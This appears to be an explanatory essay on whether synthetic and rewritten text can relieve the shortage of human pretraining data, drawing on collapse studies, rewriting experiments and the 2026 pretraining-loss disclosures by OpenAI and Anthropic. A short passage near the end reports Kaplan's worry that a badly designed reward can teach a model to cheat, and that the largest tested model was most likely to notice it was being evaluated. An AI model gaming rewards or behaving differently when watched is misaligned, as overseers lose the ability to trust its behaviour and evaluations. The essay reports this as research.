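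In language, rare content disappears first. If one document in a million mentions a fact, a new sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of omitting it, and later generations cannot recover it once it is lost. Suresh and colleagues showed that, in a simple model of this process, a word that occurred m times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−m/k) chance of surviving k generations. A word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations, but the lower bound for a word that occurred once is only 1%. They conclude that collapse takes a long time when datasets are large, provided that the models learn almost as well as the data allows.

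### Keeping the human text

Shumailov and colleagues discarded all or most of the human text at each step, which no developer has to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. The researchers pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose from generation to generation. When the researchers kept all the stories, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on an equally large dataset of purely new stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger dataset does not explain the difference.

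The researchers could explain the difference exactly for a simple linear model. Each generation adds some sampling error to the errors it inherits. If every dataset replaces the last, those errors all count in full, and after k generations the squared error is proportional to

1 + 1 + 1 + … = k.

If the datasets accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data at generation i, so its squared error counts for 1/i². The total is then proportional to

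1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

Evidence that the harm is limited doesn't show that model-written text improves a model, though. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Some theorists also define collapse more strictly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing meanings of the term, quotes the view that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks almost to nothing. It also cites contrary results in which the error probably stays bounded even as the human-written share of the internet shrinks toward zero.

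Real web pages don't come labelled as human or synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, a paper from November, studied a bell curve that is refitted to a growing pool in which nobody can tell the two apart. Each new batch mixes fresh real samples with samples from the current curve. They proved that the curve converges on the truth exactly when this sum, taken over all batches t, grows without limit:

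Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of all data so far).

With batches of equal size, the second factor is about 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound, so the curve eventually converges to the correct one. If the real share itself falls as 1/t, the sum becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays finite, and the curve converges to an incorrect one.

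As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half it improves more slowly. If 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data is real. On this model, a developer who can't filter machine-written pages out of the web gets slower learning instead of collapse.

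#### Choosing among a model's outputs

Developers can also filter model-written text before training on it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the model couldn't pick out the good ones, and the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%. New models trained on unfiltered answers did worse than the original model, but even imperfect selection could produce a new model that did better.

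For tasks with two possible answers, Feng and colleagues derived how good the selection has to be. Let φ be the share of right answers that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones. Given unlimited data and independent errors, the new model learns the task perfectly if the old model's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite if it is above. Without any selection, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones raises it to 91%. The formula only requires right answers to outnumber wrong ones in the data that remains. Real verifiers, such as the model judges that grade with rubrics, break the assumption of independent errors.

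A stronger model is also not always better at selecting training examples. In an experiment with news summaries written by Meta's Llama-2, selecting the examples with the newer Llama-3 worked less well than selecting them with Llama-2 itself.

### Rewriting real documents

For pretraining, developers mostly have a model rewrite human documents rather than generate text from scratch, so most of the facts still come from people. Rewriting could help because a model trained several times on the same page can lower its loss by memorising the wording, whereas different versions of the page share only the content.

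Companies already do this on a large scale. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes two trillion tokens of rewritten text, and DatologyAI tested the approach with trillions of tokens in its 2025 paper *BeyondWeb*. According to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), *BeyondWeb* found that the benefit persists at that scale and that using a model larger than about 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting adds little.

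The same review of earlier work describes an October 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, who trained more than a thousand models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. The best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text, and rewritten text alone did worse than web pages. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports that Kang and colleagues found a speed-up of five to ten times. If that means reaching the same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens, and 70% of those tokens are human, the model needs only 7% to 14% as much human text. But a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, and it had learned from far more text than that.

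#### Which rewrites work

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the options systematically in April 2026. For most tests they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them web pages and half rewrites, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web dataset, DCLM, gave 13.8 points. Most of the rewriting instructions from earlier projects did no better than that, but four new ones did:

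| Web page rewritten as | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem with a solution | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Table with a question about it | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The rewriting model had to be competent but not large. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model, it scored 14.4 with rewrites from a 270-million-parameter model, 16.9 with rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter model, and 16.7 with rewrites from a 27-billion-parameter model. If the gain came mainly from a stronger model's knowledge, the largest rewriter should have helped most. That it didn't is indirect evidence that good rewriting makes existing content easier to learn.

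Variety in the rewrites mattered more than how closely a model followed instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions for mathematical problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000, but in a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 rewrites began with the same word. SmolLM2, an open model of the same size, finished only 68% of its solutions, but its rewrites made better training data. Qwen3's repetition is a mild form of the narrowing that Shumailov and colleagues described, and it appeared after a single generation.

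Rewriting may also let developers use text they now discard. A model trained on low-quality web pages scored 8.8, and one trained on high-quality pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of the high-quality pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score to 13.0. Epoch's estimate of the stock counts only usable web text, so a method that makes more web text usable would enlarge the stock.

Cost is hardly an obstacle. Niklaus and colleagues published 486 billion tokens of rewrites, which took about 14,700 GPU-hours to produce. At that rate, writing 300 trillion tokens, as many as in Epoch's estimate, would take about 9 million GPU-hours, or $18 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. This calculation doesn't show whether a model would learn anything from the tokens beyond the first trillion.

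Rewriting pages as tables raised the result on one reading test by nearly 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Part of the improvement may come from practice with the format, since many benchmarks and many rewrites consist of short questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues raise this problem and recommend keeping web pages in the mixture for the variety of their language.

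### Getting more from a fixed stock

Those experiments had plenty of fresh web text. In a real shortage, the developer has a fixed amount of text and more computing power than it can use. Yu and Xiong created this situation in May 2026 by giving models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the compute-optimal rule calls for.

The SynPro method works in a loop. A model trains on the human text and a first set of rewrites until it stops improving. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rewriting model, which writes a new set from the same human documents, and training continues on all the text accumulated so far. The rewriting model is rewarded for passages that are clear, faithful to the source, and useful to the model in training. The method estimates usefulness by measuring how much that model's loss on a passage falls after brief training on a separate set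 of reference tasks. The loop ran three times before the gains stopped.

Yu and Xiong express the results in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would have given the same benchmark scores in a single pass:

| Model | Human text available | Effective tokens, repeating it | Effective tokens, SynPro | Gain over repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2× |
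| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7× |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4× |

At the frontier, a gain of 3.4 times would support about 12 times as much computing power under the compute-optimal rule, or a little under two years of growth at the recent pace. But the gain shrinks as the models get larger, and the largest model here is a thousandth of the compute-optimal size for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

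The rewriting model had also been trained on far more than the 0.8 billion tokens in the smallest test, so it could have added outside knowledge. Yu and Xiong checked for this. When turning documents into questions and answers, the original rewriting model was faithful to the source 35% of the time, and SynPro's version 96%. When they removed the reward for faithfulness, the gain over repeating fell from 5.2 to 2.1 times. Outside knowledge evidently didn't produce most of the benefit, and invented material reduced it.

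The two larger models also outscored models trained on the same total amount of fresh human text, which is harder to dismiss. Rewritten pages can hardly contain more information than new ones. The reference tasks that guided the rewriting came from FLAN, a collection of questions and instructions that resembles the benchmarks but doesn't overlap with them. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model continues ordinary text, the models trained on fresh pages scored higher at every size. But Yu and Xiong report that the loss on other text also improved, so practice at answering questions isn't the whole explanation.

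#### A test of the loss itself

In October 2026, Roberts and colleagues came closest to testing whether synthetic text can overcome the limit set by the supply of human-written text. They gave models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters a fixed 5 billion tokens of web text. For each model, they trained a rewriting model of the same size on the same text, so it couldn't draw on a larger dataset. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of example rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, used to teach the rewriting models to follow instructions.

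They also charged for the rewriting. If N is the size of the model in training, D the number of tokens, R the share that are rewrites, and N_r the size of the rewriting model, the total cost is

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD.

The second term is the compute for reading each source document and writing the new version, each of which takes two operations per parameter per token. If the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained and rewrites make up half the data, rewriting adds a third to the training compute.

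Even so, the best mixture reached a lower loss than the best run on human text alone at every model size. Without rewrites, repeating the human text stopped helping after about three passes, and further repetition made the models worse. The best share of rewrites rose with the budget. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 13% when the budget allowed three passes over the human text and 71% when it allowed 24. At the smaller budgets, repeated human text was still better for answering questions.

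This result is the most direct support for the fourth claim, that synthetic data relieves the shortage of pretraining text. The rewriting model was weaker than the model it helped to train and contained almost no information beyond the same 5 billion tokens, so the improvement must come mainly from learning the human text more thoroughly.

### Repeating the text with stronger regularisation

Part of the advantage of rewriting may come from the way researchers usually repeat data. A model trained on the same text many times starts to memorise it, and some remedies take less compute than writing new versions. One is weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling all the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step.

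Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on only 100 million tokens, repeated many times. A model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay and other settings tuned to match. This lowered its perplexity from 48 to 31. They then also trained models on copies of the text with random tokens blanked out, which further lowered the loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the blanking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much human text, beyond the gain from weight decay.

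Any rewriting method should therefore be judged against well-regularised repetition, a stronger baseline than repetition with standard settings. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, human text stopped helping after three passes, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap. Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, while the formula behind the compute-optimal rule assumes that it hurts them equally. All of these remedies are therefore more valuable for frontier models, if they still work at that scale.

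Qin and colleagues doubt that rewriting will. They compared repetition and paraphrasing in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β,

where D is the fresh text, D′ the repeated or paraphrased text, and η the worth of one such token compared with a fresh one. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. As D′ grows, η falls so fast that ηD′ approaches a ceiling, and the ceiling is lower for larger models. Their fitted constants give these ceilings at 20 fresh tokens per parameter:

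| Model size | Most that repeating can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 8 times the fresh text | 7 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

Under this forecast, paraphrasing is almost useless for any model of commercial size, and even unlimited repetition is only equivalent to having about two and a half times as much text.

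Roberts and colleagues dispute the forecast. In a separate experiment with plentiful human text, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model with about a third of its data rewritten by another model, SmolLM2. Its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on human text alone. This doesn't settle the question, because SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including large collections of code and mathematics that the human text in the experiment mostly lacked. A single test on programming code accounted for a third of the average improvement, while the loss on Wikipedia articles fell by only about 1%. SmolLM2 apparently filled gaps in the human text, as a stronger model does in distillation, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to do this.

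The two groups also tested different levels of text scarcity. The models that Roberts and colleagues trained on 5 billion tokens had between 1.7 and 9 human tokens per parameter, and Qin and colleagues agree that paraphrasing works best when text is that scarce. Their own forecast for a 7-billion-parameter model extrapolates a curve to more than ten times the size of the largest model they trained.

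None of these experiments reaches frontier scale. The 22-billion-parameter run used 10²² operations, one fifty-thousandth of a run of 5 × 10²⁶. Larger models certainly train on synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues list several models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and models from Nvidia and Alibaba. But to show what that text contributed, a developer would have to train the same large model twice, with and without it.

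### Reasoning traces as pretraining text

Gwern expected o1's solutions to be used to train its successors, and developers could do this during pretraining. DeepSeek did not deliberately add model-written text to R1's pretraining, and neither did Microsoft for MAI-Thinking-1. So developers can build a strong reasoning model without deliberately adding model-written reasoning to pretraining, though adding it might still help.

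Some rewritten text already resembles the reasoning attempts that reinforcement learning produces. One of SynPro's formats turns a document into a chain of reasoning. In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, mathematical problems with worked solutions were the most useful kind of rewrite, and the only kind that beat the best web text when used without any web pages mixed in. But these rewrites are short explanations based on a document, and nobody had checked the answers. Long attempts from reinforcement learning would have checked answers and include false starts and corrections. *Physics of Language Models* found that a model pretrained only on error-free solutions didn't learn to correct mistakes, which is a reason to keep some of the false starts.

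The amount of such text used to be trivial but could now be substantial. R1-Zero's attempts came to at most 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the text its base model was trained on. If Microsoft generated 128 attempts at each of its 5 million problems, each as long as the average example in DeepSeek's set, the total would be about 3.4 trillion tokens, or 11% of the 30 trillion its base model was trained on.

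But all of those tokens would be about the same 5 million problems in science, mathematics and programming. After a few dozen solutions to one problem, another probably teaches a model little, just as one more paraphrase of a page does. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by a different team, also led by a researcher named Qin, that gives some idea of where the limit lies. A 123-billion-parameter model wrote mathematical text based on web documents, and base models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters were then trained further on it. The gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, and the larger models reached that point with fewer tokens.

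Reasoning traces are therefore more likely to improve mathematical and technical data than to replace most human writing. OpenAI has not said whether it used o1's transcripts this way for o3. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly during 2026, which is evidence from models of the right size, though a lower loss can have many causes.

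## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Leading developers had treated such figures as trade secrets. These losses are the most direct evidence on the fourth claim, that synthetic data relieves the shortage of text for pretraining. If the data that o1 and o3 generated had relieved that shortage, later base models should have predicted text noticeably better.

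In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress on which developers could base safety limits. He described most other techniques in modern AI as ways of using intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset.

OpenAI held a fixed set of text from its own codebase out of training and measured the loss on it. A loss of L means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L). The last column gives scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

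| Base model of | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | |

Most of these figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet on both companies' losses.

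In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, the drop from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

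### The years of o1 and o3

GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was almost as high as GPT-4's nearly three years earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The only exception it mentions is GPT-4.5, a larger model.

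The table supports this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index, and o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Longer thinking also accounts for part of it. A better base model probably explains little of o3's lead over o1 at equal cost, because their losses differ by only 0.002.

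GPT-4.5 shows how much OpenAI could gain from better pretraining in the same period. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher. At that rate, o3's 22-point gain would have required lowering the loss by about 0.06, which would have taken nearly three years at the pace of progress then. This estimate is rough because it relies on one pair of models, which may also have differed in their later training.

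Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. When Epoch AI estimated how much reasoning training was worth, it assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with that training added. The equal losses make this assumption more plausible.

The reasoning models therefore improved despite slow progress in pretraining and did not speed that progress up. OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). One likely reason is that reasoning helps with what a model can work out, such as the result of a calculation, while much of the uncertainty about the next token in a program comes from arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

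Gwern expected o1's solutions to become training data for its successors. If OpenAI added such solutions to its pretraining text in 2025, the effect on this measure was too small to notice in the models up to GPT-5.2. OpenAI may instead have used them only after pretraining, which would not change the base model's loss.

A flat loss also doesn't prove that OpenAI had run out of text. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a clearly lower loss than the models around it, so OpenAI knew how to train a better predictor, at least by making it larger. The loss may have stayed flat partly because OpenAI preferred models that were cheaper to run.

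Better pretraining and better reasoning training can also advance together. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicted each model's score on Epoch's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models were improving overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress in these models would therefore have happened even if their base models' loss had not improved. At OpenAI in 2024 and most of 2025, that share was evidently much higher.

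The reverse happened in 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and according to Pachocki, they began solving one after another when pretraining loss reached about 0.76. Reinforcement learning had also grown, so the timing alone cannot show whether that or the lower loss made the difference. But the timing is a reason not to credit the proofs of autumn 2026 entirely to practice on checked problems.

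### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own pretraining losses twelve days after OpenAI did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's publication a valuable contribution but argued against relying on loss to set limits.

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
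| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are a third of OpenAI's because each company tests on its own code, not because Anthropic's models are three times better. Only the slopes can therefore be compared, as the Japanese site oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

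From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold, and including its own unreleased model would make the recent decline even steeper. Pretraining progress therefore seems to have sped up at both companies, but something particular to OpenAI probably accounts for much of the sharp bend in its loss curve.

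### Whether the fall is real

OpenAI doesn't name the cause of the fall in 2026. Critics have asked first whether the measurement itself could have produced the bend.

One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4o and o4-mini use the o200k tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older one, cl100k, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. If the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.91 per token gives GPT-4 a total of 910 for the file. If the new one cuts the same file into 950, a loss of 0.904 gives GPT-4o a total of 859. The total is almost 6% lower, while the loss per token is less than 1% lower.

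An uncorrected tokenizer change of this kind would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not affect comparisons among later models that share a tokenizer, which probably include GPT-4o, o1 and o3, since OpenAI released o4-mini alongside o3. A tokenizer change could have caused the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that cuts text into shorter pieces.

Toby Ord, who had earlier questioned how much reinforcement learning contributes, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Ord also objects that the test consists of code. Developers have been training recent models on more code, so a model could get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting anything else. Raschka (2026),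 in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that can still produce gains.

Ivanov tested the second objection on the open models by measuring their losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his results changed little whichever one he used. That is fairly good evidence that loss on code is a fair guide to loss on other text. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's models, because nobody outside the company can repeat the test on them. Another drawback of testing on code in 2026 is that models now write a great deal of it, and any model-written code in the held-out set would be easier for later models to predict.

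One of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a limit also applies to the existing record. A developer can change a model's measured loss without changing the quality of the final product, for example by altering how the training steps shrink towards the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Customers don't choose a product for its low loss, so a company that wanted to appear within a limit could report a higher loss at almost no commercial cost. OpenAI had no such limit, so deliberate distortion is unlikely, but ordinary changes in its training methods between 2022 and 2026 could have moved the loss in either direction.

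Kaplan's other two objections are about safety policy. A limit on loss would not account for improvements from reinforcement learning, so it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four related models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

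According to 机器之心, METR estimated that the improvement in loss accelerated by between four and ten times, but found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's scores on Epoch's capability index. One would expect this difference if the acceleration in loss were partly an artefact. It would also occur if base models had really improved but later training had slowed down or had not yet made full use of them.

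### More computing power and a backlog of research

Steady growth in computing power lowers the loss, but should not by itself produce a bend like the one in 2026. In the usual formulas, each doubling of computing power removes a fixed proportion of the loss that a better model could avoid. Suppose that avoidable part is 0.30 and a year's growth in computing power removes a tenth of it. The loss then falls by 0.030 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.024 in the third. For the loss to start falling seven times as fast, a developer would have to increase its computing power very suddenly or use it much more efficiently.

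OpenAI may have done both. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong contributor gw argues that public information explains most of the bend. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model nicknamed Spud, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Large training runs usually take three or four months each, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for one or two more.

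gw doesn't claim to have shown that this happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the comparison with Anthropic, whose loss fell more steadily before 2026 and accelerated less. It also changes what the sevenfold figure means. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, and if the bend comes mostly from a backlog, that average is a better guide to the future than 0.156.

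OpenAI's chart gives the date of each model but not the computing power used to train it, which Raschka says he would love to see. Anthropic has disclosed a little more. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. The largest training runs elsewhere had passed that level by 2025. Kaplan says that better methods have contributed so much that the total computing power of a training run is now a poor guide to a model's ability. So bigger training runs are probably not the main reason the loss fell at Anthropic. A company can still use enormous amounts of computing power to develop better methods and generate data.

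### Help from AI systems

AI systems may also have sped up the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published four days before the losses, reported that agents could complete 46% of tasks expected to take a human researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) adds two examples from the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said that a key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and another said that an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change.

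Help from AI could hardly have started the acceleration, though it could have sustained it. The loss began to fall faster in February 2026, a month before the agents' success rate was 23%, and the research behind that winter's models was done even earlier.

Outside evaluators have had a closer look at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that since October 2025 the abilities of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as their earlier trend. METR thought AI assistance was probably an important cause, but could not rule out others. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

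AI assistance with research lowers the loss only by helping researchers improve something else, such as the data or the model design, and many of those improvements are likely to concern data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that much past progress in pretraining data was of a kind that automated researchers could continue, by training small models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that works best.

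### Better data or better models

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold. Better algorithms and better data both contribute, but the total doesn't show how much of the decline comes from each.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used small models to separate the effect of the training data from that of the recipe for building and training the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, which gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier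 to select useful pages from the whole web.

They compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. They could not use loss, because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data raised scores as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and six years of better recipes raised them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Adding the separate effects of data and recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so new data helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

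The 12-fold gain came from higher-quality text. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had 9 billion, so the experiment shows the benefit of selecting better text when text is plentiful. A developer who selects strictly from a limited stock has to train on the remaining text repeatedly. Patel and Han warn that dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection give worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

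The largest frontier runs use more than ten million times as much computing power, and the result may not hold at that scale. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may learn the useful parts of a mediocre collection anyway. Improvements in model design also tend to matter more as models grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design that activates only part of the model for each token saves a tenth of the computing power in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han accept this, and say that the main achievement of work on model design was to make very large training runs possible, which experiments with small models cannot measure.

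Their figures do seem to be incomplete. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Epoch's estimates for the field are several times higher, and improvements that work only at large scale could explain part of the difference.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, although they say that AI companies obviously use it widely. If it can't add to the stock of useful text, they expect pretraining to lose its main source of progress, because there is no second internet to train on and selecting better text from a fixed stock helps only so much. They have no particular reason to think that this will happen. In small experiments, training on rewritten text has lowered the loss when human text was scarce, and Kaplan mentions synthetic data among Anthropic's uses of computing power. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much of its pretraining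 text was written by models, or what the loss would have been without it.

The recent training runs may not have been short of text. The compute-optimal rule calls for about 18 trillion tokens for a run of 10²⁶ operations, or 6% of Epoch's estimate of the stock of human text. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less computing power than that, so under this rule the company could have lowered its loss with human text alone. But Patel and Han report that developers overtrain some frontier models by a factor of up to 100. With that much overtraining, a run of the same size would need about 180 trillion tokens, or 60% of the stock, and developers would find it much harder to do without text written by models.
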